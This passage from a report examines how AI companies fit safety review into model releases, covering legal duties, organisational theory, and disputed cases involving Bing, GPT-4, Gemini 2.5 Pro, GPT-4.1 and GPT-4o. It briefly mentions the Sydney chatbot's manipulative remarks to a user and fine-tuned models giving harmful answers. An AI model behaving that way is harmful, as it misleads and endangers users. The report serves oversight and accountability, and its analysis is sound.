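# How safety review fails when AI developers add it to product releases

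## How an AI company releases a product, and where safety review was added

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train large models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and sell access to them or build them into other products. Like other software companies, each has a release process, a fixed sequence of steps for getting a candidate model or feature to users. In the last few years these companies have also taken on a duty to check that their releases are not dangerous. They do this through safety review, the tests, judgements and sign-offs meant to establish that a model or feature is safe enough to release.

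AI companies had established processes for releasing software before anyone asked them to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. When they took on that job, they mostly fitted it into the existing release steps. Reviewers therefore have to look for reasons not to release a product while nearly everyone else in the process is trying to release it by a certain date. How well the review works depends a good deal on routine details, such as which version of the model the testers get and how many days before the launch they get it.

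### From training run to rollback

Training a model begins with pre-training, in which the developer's computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. In post-training, engineers show the model examples of good answers and then reward it for answers that score well. Research teams own this work, and their schedule depends on chips, because a large run ties up computing power for weeks or months while the next project waits. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere set out a blueprint for safety testing. In a footnote, they advise developers not to assume that a training run will keep to schedule, and to have other useful work ready for the chips in case they must pause it.

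During training, the team saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and chooses one as the candidate for release. Checkpoints from the same training run can behave differently, so a test result strictly applies only to the checkpoint tested. If the team keeps improving the model during testing, users will get a version that differs from the one tested.

The company tests the candidate's quality with automated question sets in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and has staff talk to the model and report how it behaves. (The steps here roughly follow the order in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).) If the results look good, the product team runs an A/B test, a trial in which some users get the new version and others the old, and compares their responses. An A/B test has to run long enough to collect a useful number of responses, but safety testing has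 no natural minimum length and can always be cut short. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum duration.

Next, a product executive or, for a major model, the chief executive usually decides whether to launch. By this point there is normally a launch date, which tends to depend on a conference, a contract with a large customer, or a rival's announcement rather than on the testing. The 2023 blueprint also advises developers to avoid firm promises to customers or investors that a certain model will appear on a certain day, or at least to keep the freedom to substitute a smaller or less risky version.

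After the release is approved, engineers roll the model out in stages, first to a small share of users or a few chosen customers and then to the rest, while an operations team watches for errors, complaints and signs of abuse. If something goes wrong, they can roll back by switching users to the previous version. The option to roll back is a safeguard, but it is also a tempting reason to launch early. Rolling back cannot undo harm that has already happened, and developers cannot roll back a model whose weights they have published for anyone to download.

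Companies divide this work differently, and outsiders see little of how they do it, so the owners named here are only typical.

### Where the safety duties went in

Shevlane and colleagues propose safety testing at every stage of development and release. Before a large training run, developers would test smaller or older models for early signs of danger. They would test again at intervals during the run, assess the risks before release, and keep testing afterwards, because users find unforeseen uses and the developer keeps changing the model. The central tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, deceive people or help to build a weapon.

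The timing of a bad test result limits what a developer can do about it. A team that finds a dangerous capability midway through training can change the training method or switch to a smaller model. A week before launch, it can delay, restrict the product or go ahead, and by then a delay burdens people who had no part in the testing. Shevlane and colleagues also proposed that a developer's internal testers be independent of the teams that build the model and that they report directly to the company's leaders, presumably so that the builders cannot filter out bad results.

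Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) almost has to happen near the launch, because red teamers need a model close to its final form. The same is largely true of safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who gets access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard risk management procedure as a loop in which a developer that finds an unacceptable risk adds a safeguard, assesses the risk again, and repeats this until the risk is acceptable. Nobody can know beforehand how many rounds this will take, but the launch date is already set.

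Tests also differ in what happens when a model fails them. A blocking evaluation is a test that a model must pass to be released. The company only records the results of other tests. A long list of tests is therefore little evidence that a dangerous model would be stopped, unless the developer also discloses which tests are blocking.

The final step before release is approval. In many companies, a committee compares the evaluation results with the company's capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger safeguards once a model reaches them. The committee then either approves the release or advises the executive who does. This decision takes some judgement even when the thresholds are set in advance. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that evaluators always judge a result against some standard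 of what is "safe enough", and that they have already made a similar judgement when they choose what to measure.

Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration decides how often a catastrophic accident may happen. AI developers, by contrast, set their own thresholds and use them in different ways. Meta tied its thresholds to outcomes such as "do not release" and described safeguards only in general terms, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI tied each level to specific protections. Developers often leave out any safety margin, so if a test underestimates the model or a safeguard works less well than expected, the true risk can exceed the threshold while the measured risk stays below it.

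The last addition to the process is the system card (some companies call it a model card), a document in which a developer reports on a model's testing and risks. The card should appear with the product, so its writers work to the product's deadline.

Developers also use new models internally, often before anyone outside the company can. Outsiders know far less about these decisions than about decisions to release models to the public. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that developers may largely lack internal rules for them.

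### Three kinds of duty

The duties behind these steps fall into three kinds, which differ mainly in who can change them and who can enforce them.

A company's safety framework is a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was an early example. The company writes the framework, interprets it and can rewrite it.

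Voluntary public commitments are promises that companies make together, usually to a government. In July 2023, seven developers promised the White House they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Often the only penalty for breaking such a promise is some damage to the company's reputation.

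Legal requirements came last. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The Act therefore requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework, though they still choose its thresholds.

In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must test them, including by red teaming, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply, and the Code also covers release decisions. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a developer has to apply risk thresholds with a safety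 margin and explain in a report on the model why it is going ahead with the release. If the risk stays unacceptable after further safeguards, the developer should hold the model back or withdraw it.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Their frameworks must describe how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, defined roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They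 must also report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same template. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and bars a large developer from deploying a model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, 2026). The statement is a registration that lists owners, addresses and contacts, and it involves no judgement about the model.

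Illinois' SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, adds an outside check. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and from 1 January 2028 they must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The Act gives no separate starting date for the transparency report, and lawyers seem to disagree about when that duty begins. Wilson Sonsini puts most provisions in 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to list the report among the duties that begin in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor verifies that the company followed the Act's requirements and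 has adequate internal controls, but does not verify that a particular model was safe to release.

None of these three state laws sets a minimum time for testing or lets an agency refuse a launch because the model looks dangerous. The transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer can publish it at the same time as the product, and a system card counts as the report. The laws mostly require companies to do what they have said they will do. In New York, for example, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

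Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute by 2 December 2026. A pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, could narrow what states may do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), it would bar new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors now wants stronger state rules to survive.

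### Ideas from the study of organisations

Other industries put safety checks inside production processes long before AI developers did, and the people who studied the results left a useful vocabulary.

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), argued that firms do most of what they do by routine. A routine is a repeated pattern of work that an organisation follows without making a new decision each time, such as a restaurant kitchen closing down in the same order every night. Nelson and Winter also thought of routines as truces, settlements among people with different interests over who does what. On that view, a new safety check that can delay a launch reopens the settlement, and the people whose launch it delays have a reason to bargain for a weaker check.

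Three more of the ideas come from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, or at least became widely known through *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Production pressure is the pressure to stay on schedule and maintain output, which makes safety work look like delay. A builder under this pressure might load a concrete floor before it has cured because the next crew arrives on Monday. Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety rule because nothing bad has happened yet. For example, a driver might ignore the oil light nervously for a week and no longer notice it by the third month. Structural secrecy is the loss of safety information between teams and levels of an organisation without anyone hiding it. For instance, a night nurse records a patient's bad reaction in the ward notes, but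 the pharmacist uses another system and sends up the same drug the next day.

Vaughan thought the problem was that NASA's managers had largely followed the rules as they had come to understand them, not that they had knowingly risked lives. Anyone who investigates a failed AI release by looking only for the person who broke a rule may therefore miss the cause.

Decoupling is the separation of a formal procedure from the decisions it is supposed to govern, as when office staff sign a fire-drill sheet without leaving their desks. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony" that organisations often adopt procedures because outsiders expect them, and then keep those procedures apart from the actual work. From outside, decoupling can look just like production pressure, since either may result in a test that changes nothing. The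 difference would show if the testers were given another month. If production pressure was the problem, the extra time should produce findings that affect the launch decision. Under decoupling, the findings may be excellent, but the launch would go ahead as it would have done anyway.

Finally, a compounding failure is one in which a weakness disables the checks that should have caught it, or causes them to give wrong results. For example, a short circuit can start a fire in a house and also cut the power to the smoke alarm. The idea has no single author, but Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) developed a closely related one about how small faults interact in complex systems. In a release process, the cause can be as ordinary as moving the launch date a week earlier. This leaves less time for the tests, for the committee that reads the results and for the staff who write the system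 card, so all of these checks are weakest at the same time.

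## Releases that went out before or without the required review

The simplest way for a safety review to fail is for a company to release a model to users before the reviewers have finished, or without sending it to them at all. Microsoft has admitted to doing this with an early version of GPT-4. Google and OpenAI faced milder complaints in spring 2025. Both companies said they had tested their new models, but Google published its safety report three weeks after the release, and OpenAI decided that its model did not need a report.

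### The Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2023

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company can release an OpenAI model to the public. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a document for the British government ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit. According to that document, the board's procedures date from 2021, well before any law or public promise called for them. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go to the board before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include use in a Microsoft product. Staff prepared a file for the board recording the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then did its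 own review of the finished product.

Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that at least one deployment had bypassed the board, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Someone had told him that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He said the board found out from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more widely.

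Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied this, saying that the tests in India had used no OpenAI model. He withdrew the denial after the article appeared, and said that Microsoft had done "more research" and discovered a "small flight" (a trial on a small share of users) in which some of Bing's answers came from a forerunner of GPT-4. Shaw added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although they received approval later. The version of the article syndicated to the NZ Herald includes the denial but not the withdrawal.

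Microsoft had given another account in February 2023. According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*, a spokesperson said that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That statement and Shaw's later one can both be true, since a two-year trial can change models partway through. This might also help explain the missed review. If the chat feature was already running in India, the product team may have seen a new model in it as another experiment rather than a release. Shaw gave no reason in the statements that Roose quotes, so this is a guess. But A/B tests normally come before launch approval, so a team following the usual order could easily expose users to a model that no safety reviewer has seen.

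In February 2023 Roose published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and told him he was unhappily married. Microsoft and OpenAI then hurried to reassure the public. According to Fortune (2023), users in India appear to have encountered the same chatbot months earlier in a small test, so Microsoft had some warning. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers from the early model before Microsoft built it into Bing.

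Microsoft's defence is that the wider launch did go through review. Its 2023 document describes extensive red teaming of the model with OpenAI, then many rounds on Bing Chat, before a limited preview opened to the public. Shaw likewise said that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the technology that Microsoft released in early 2023. It is unclear how a predecessor could have been at work in 2023 if the board's procedures date from 2021, though the committee may have changed its name or membership. A gradual rollout is also a reasonable safety measure, because a small trial reveals faults while few people are exposed to them.

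That last argument would justify a small trial that the reviewers had agreed to, but it is weaker for a trial they learned about from complaints. By the time the board considered the Indian test, it could no longer protect the people who had taken part, and refusing would have meant asking a business partner to withdraw something already running. Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing rests on his word, and he had left the company in protest. Still, Microsoft's account of approval after the fact is fairly consistent with his claim.

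### What OpenAI's directors heard

OpenAI also had a separate board of directors, which oversaw the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors did not review models themselves and relied largely on Altman to tell them what the Deployment Safety Board had decided.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, reconstructed some of these exchanges from insiders' accounts in her book *The Optimist* (2025). According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the committee had approved only one. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), another summary of Hagey's reporting, adds that Altman did not tell the directors about the test in India. The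 directors dismissed him in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, and he returned within days. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian deployment among the warning signs that led to the dismissal.

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether the model needed the safety board's review. OpenAI announced the model, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, at its developer conference on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the directors dismissed Altman. According to a summary of Hagey's excerpt by the podcast Jawbreaker, Altman told colleagues that OpenAI's legal team had said the model did not need that review. OpenAI's top lawyer denied saying so.

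Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified about the matter by video in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that Sam Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). The exchange that Peters reports does not include the model's name, but the details match Hagey's account of GPT-4 Turbo.

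Murati's evidence covers what Altman told her, which doesn't settle whether the safety board eventually reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released the model without a safety review, and asked David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct. He was giving an opinion on the facts as Molo stated them, so his answer doesn't establish that the review was skipped.

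Murati's testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous account, because she gave it under oath and had worked directly with Altman. But it is probably not independent of Hagey's book. Jawbreaker's summary describes Murati as one of the two executives who collected evidence against Altman in 2023, so she may also be the book's source. The lawyer's denial would be better corroboration, but it is secondhand. Musk also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because a win could have held back a competitor of his own AI company, xAI (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*). The jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a commercial company, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the safety board.

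OpenAI answered the 2024 criticisms in general terms. Its spokeswoman Lindsey Held told Roose that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems".

Even if Altman had sincerely misunderstood the lawyers, the procedure would still have a weakness, because a model could apparently skip the board when one executive reported that someone else had exempted it. Unlike a review, an exemption of this kind leaves no file for colleagues to look up, so they can check it only by asking the lawyer. The test in India left a similar gap in the records. If Microsoft's staff had prepared the usual file for the board, Shaw would presumably not have needed "more research" in 2024 to find out which model his company had used.

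### Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". Google commonly labels a model experimental, then preview, then generally available, the stage at which it treats the model as a finished product. Within days it opened the experimental version to free users of the Gemini app, and in early April it began selling developers access to a preview version. It published no model card with any of these steps. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the first release.

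Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had not published a model card because the release was experimental, a limited way to collect feedback before the full launch. She said Google had already carried out safety tests and red teaming, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Gülen (2025) notes in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google, unlike its rivals, published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

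The release does not seem to have been limited. *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* reports that the experimental model led Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It scored 1437, against 1406 for the version of OpenAI's GPT-4o behind it. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most advanced model for complex tasks. *Google breaks its promises*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

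*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the missing model card as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the American government and at international summits. In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised to publish reports, including the results of safety evaluations, for "all new significant model public releases". The commitments covered only models more powerful overall than those already on the market, and they set no deadline for the reports. Google could therefore argue that a report a few weeks late still kept the promise, or that an experimental release was not yet the kind of release the promise meant. The first argument fits the wording better, but a report that arrives after millions of people have started using a model is too late to inform their decision to use it. The second argument seems weak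 because anyone could use the model free of charge and it led a public ranking.

Complaints continued after Google published the card. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Gülen reports that experts found too little detail in it to judge the model's risks, and that Google kept some of its safety findings for a separate audit. In the version of 16 April, Google wrote that it would publish additional reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, "including one coming soon". On 9 May, Google replaced that sentence with a remark that it might update model cards from time to time, for example to include new evaluations. Google may only have decided to put those results in the cards, but the new wording did not make this clear to readers waiting for the separate report.

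Both versions of the card put off the detailed technical report until the model family became generally available, which happened in June. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), the card dated 27 June, refers readers to that report. So people who used the model in its first weeks had no safety report, and the fullest account appeared about three months after the release.

British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, the part of Google that develops Gemini, of a breach of trust that August. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes the company's reply that it was meeting its public commitments, including those it had made in Seoul. The company said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, "undergo rigorous safety checks", some by the British government's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. This may well be true, but the lawmakers were complaining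 about the delay in publishing. Without a published report, outsiders had to take the company's word for what it had tested and when.

### GPT-4.1, April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its card. At first only developers could use it, through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI published no system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Companies use "frontier" for the most capable models at the time, but they do not agree on how capable a model must be to qualify.

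OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as a large improvement over GPT-4o, then its standard model for most users. It reported that GPT-4.1 solved about 55% of the problems on a common test of software repair, compared with about 33% for GPT-4o. In May it added the model to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, then defended the decision in more detail. He said that GPT-4.1 brought no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released with a system card two days after GPT-4.1. OpenAI also opened a web page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1, a month after the model's release.

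Heidecke's argument works well for dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI had tested a stronger model and found it below the thresholds for serious biological or cyber risk, a weaker model was probably below them too, and reviewers would have learned little from a full set of tests on it. OpenAI had concluded that o3 did not reach the "High" level in any category the company tracked.

The argument does not carry over to other kinds of risk. A less capable model can still be easier to misuse, or behave worse, than a more capable one, because both depend on how the developer trained it. Owain Evans, a researcher in Oxford, and his colleagues had earlier found that models trained further on insecure computer code also began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Within about a week of GPT-4.1's release, Evans reported that it did this at a substantially higher rate than GPT-4o. The finding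 concerns a model after extra training, so it does not establish that ordinary users of GPT-4.1 were in danger, but it does weaken the assumption that a model behind the frontier has nothing new for a safety report to cover.

### Who assigns the label

In each of these cases, the duty to review or report depended on a label. The Deployment Safety Board's review applied to a model's "first release" once the model had crossed a threshold, Google's reporting policy covered models that were no longer "experimental", and OpenAI's system cards covered "frontier" models. The person who decides whether the label fits, and therefore whether the duty applies, usually works for the company and often wants the launch to go ahead.

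Deciding that a model does not need review is easier than overriding a review. An executive who launches a model against the reviewers' advice has to disagree with named colleagues about written findings, but there are no findings to dispute if the executive has classified the model as an experiment or a variant of an existing one. That classification looks administrative and may be entirely sincere. Production pressure can still influence it, because several descriptions of a new model are usually defensible and only some of them allow it to launch on schedule.

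Using such labels to decide what to test is also circular, because the review is partly meant to find out whether a model is dangerous enough to need a full review. A company that exempts a model as "not frontier" has already estimated the answer, normally from scores on tests of general ability. This is tolerable when the estimate rests on a close comparison with a model that reviewers have examined, as Heidecke claimed for GPT-4.1. It would be much less tolerable for a model trained by a new method, which might be strong in areas that the general tests miss.

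Companies have to sort changes by risk because they make many small ones for every new model. If reviewers had to examine each change in full, they would either delay everything or start approving changes without reading them. The same problem arises in OpenAI's treatment of a small GPT-4o update as low-risk and in Meta's sorting of its product launches. To make the sorting harder to manipulate, a company could send every model to review by default and require anyone who wants an exemption to give the reason in writing. It could also give the sorting to someone with no stake in the launch date. With GPT-4 Turbo, a signed note from the legal department would have quickly settled the question that Murati and Altman's colleagues later disputed.

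Another approach is to use a trigger that involves less judgement, such as the computing-power threshold in California's SB 53. The threshold also counts computing power used for later modifications, so a developer cannot avoid it by calling a new model an update. However, the developer still does the counting, and computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a model trained with less of it can be more capable if its developers used better methods. The Act also requires a report for a new model or a "substantially modified" version, so someone at the company still has to decide what is substantial.

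### When Google and OpenAI publish now

Google's timing has improved. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists an update date of 18 November 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro and 17 December 2025 for Gemini 3 Flash, the days Google launched the two models. An update date marks the latest revision, so both cards must have existed by launch day. Gemini 3 Pro was officially still a preview at launch, which suggests that Google no longer waits for general availability before it publishes a card. The dates don't show how complete the cards are, and the 2025 complaint was also about completeness.

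OpenAI appears to have moved in the same direction. It published a system card with GPT-5 in August 2025. When it released GPT-5.1 that November, it added a short supplement to that card instead of declaring the new version exempt. TechCrunch noted in its report on the Musk trial that OpenAI publishes its model evaluations and its safety framework.

The criticism and the law came close together, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to each. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a month after the British lawmakers' protest. The Act requires a transparency report by the day of deployment, so a late card like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably break the law there. However, a developer does not count as deploying a model if it gives outsiders access primarily to develop or evaluate it, an exception that could matter for releases labelled "experimental". A closed trial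 with a few hundred testers would qualify. A company that offered a model free to the public would find it harder to justify using the exception, but the company would be the first to decide whether it applied.

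## The shortened safety tests before the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI put GPT-4o through safety review before launching it on 13 May 2024. The dispute is over how much time the reviewers had. The company's leaders set the launch date, and the team that tested for the most serious dangers had about a week.

GPT-4o, which works with text, images and audio, was OpenAI's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework, adopted in 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. In a 2024 safety update, OpenAI said it would not release a model that scored above "Medium" risk until new safeguards had brought the score back down, so the framework's tests were officially blocking evaluations.

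### What happened in spring 2024

Most of what outsiders know about the tests comes from a Washington Post report of July 2024. Three unnamed people told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet the launch date. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party to celebrate the product. One source said "We basically failed at the process" and complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

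The best-supported part of this account is that the tests took place within one week, because a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed it. He called the timing "squeezed" but insisted that a week was enough. Lindsey Held, the company's spokeswoman, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The accounts of the early party invitation and the staff complaints come from unnamed people who spoke to the Post. Held did not dispute either account in the remarks that the Post printed.

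Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on long-term dangers, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Their remarks make the Post's account more believable, but neither man gave a first-hand account of the week of GPT-4o tests. Saunders had left in February, before the tests, and Leike was writing about the company's priorities in general.

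The representative also described preparations that count in OpenAI's favour. In April, when he realised that time would be tight, he went to the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, and they agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. The team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group, a new board that reads the test results and advises the leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gives this group a fast-track process for emergencies, but in this case the hurry was due to a product launch.

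The safety work on GPT-4o as a whole took more than a week. OpenAI reported in its 2024 update that more than 70 outside experts helped red-team the model, and that staff built tests around weaknesses in earlier checkpoints. Much of that work presumably came before the final week, when OpenAI ran the tests under its Preparedness Framework.

According to the Post, staff expected GPT-4o to pass those tests, but many were dismayed that the company treated them as an afterthought. Production pressure seems to explain this better than decoupling, in which the tests would have changed nothing, whatever the results. The fallback plan is evidence against decoupling, since the leaders had at least agreed on what to do about a bad result.

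### How a fixed date takes time from testing

Suppose a company sets a launch date eight weeks away. It allows four weeks to finish post-training, one week for quality checks and three weeks for safety tests. Post-training then overruns by a week, and the quality checks uncover a fault that takes another week to fix.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 1–5 |
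| Quality checks and fixes | Week 5 | Weeks 6–7 |
| Safety tests | Weeks 6–8 | Week 8 |
| Launch | End of week 8 | End of week 8 |

The two lost weeks are a quarter of the whole schedule but two thirds of the testing time. The earlier teams took the time they needed, and the testers got what was left because they came last. This could happen without anyone deciding that safety mattered less than the product. Researchers who finish post-training a week early will probably spend that week improving the model, so the testers are less likely to gain that time than to lose time to a delay. Over many launches, testers will therefore tend to get less time than planned, even if early finishes are as common as delays.

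A hypothetical schedule helps to explain how staff and management could describe the same week so differently, though the Post did not report how long OpenAI had originally meant to test GPT-4o. Suppose the testers had planned to run their tests in the first week, fix problems in the second and test again in the third. With only one week left, they could still run every test, so the company could truthfully say that it completed them. The testers could also fairly say that the process failed, because a bad result would have come too late for them to fix the problem and check the fix.

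One remedy is to give testers a fixed period by setting the launch for three weeks after they receive the final model. Delays in training would then postpone the launch instead of shortening the tests. Executives are least likely to accept a postponement when a rival is about to announce something.

OpenAI's fallback plan was to keep the launch date and release an older version of the model, which would have been less disruptive than a delay. This would have worked well if the newer version had clearly failed its tests. An ambiguous result would have been harder to handle, because the usual response is to run more tests and there was no time for them. The leaders would have had to choose between the two versions within days, and they wanted to launch the newer one. The effects of deadlines in drug approval suggest that reviewers can feel this kind of pressure even when they do not work for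 the developer.

### What the lawsuits allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they alleged that Altman had moved up the deadline for the May launch to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

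The family's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), by the lawyer Jay Edelson and colleagues, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model the next day. It also alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming.

The Raines' complaint makes its allegations about OpenAI's internal decisions "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for something a party believes but did not witness. Its claim that testing was squeezed into a single week relies on "reports", and the employee it quotes is the Post's anonymous source, so it adds no independent evidence on that point. It also goes further than the Post by alleging that OpenAI compressed "months" of planned evaluation into that week.

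Other complaints have repeated these claims. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) published one on behalf of a user named Allan Brooks that accuses Altman of "deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols", in a sentence identical to one in the Raine complaint. Two from June 2026, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026), allege that testing was cut from months to a week without mentioning press reports, then quote the same anonymous employee. Counting these lawsuits as separate confirmations would mean counting the Post's article several times. Internal emails or sworn testimony about how OpenAI chose the launch date would be much stronger evidence.

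OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Times of AI reports that the company also says it evaluated GPT-4o extensively for mental-health risks before launch.

Even if OpenAI did rush the tests under the Preparedness Framework, more time for them probably would not have helped Adam Raine. Those tests looked for catastrophic dangers, whereas the lawsuit concerns long, intimate conversations with a vulnerable teenager. The Raine complaint has a better argument about how OpenAI tested for self-harm. Its lawyers infer from the GPT-5 system card that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o mostly with single questions, and that the model scored 100% on self-harm instructions in those tests. When OpenAI later tested it with conversations of several turns, the score fell to 73.5%, though the later test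 may also have used harder material, which could explain part of the drop. Another month of single questions would probably have produced another perfect score, so extra time would have helped only if the testers had used it to devise a different test.

### Testing times in 2025

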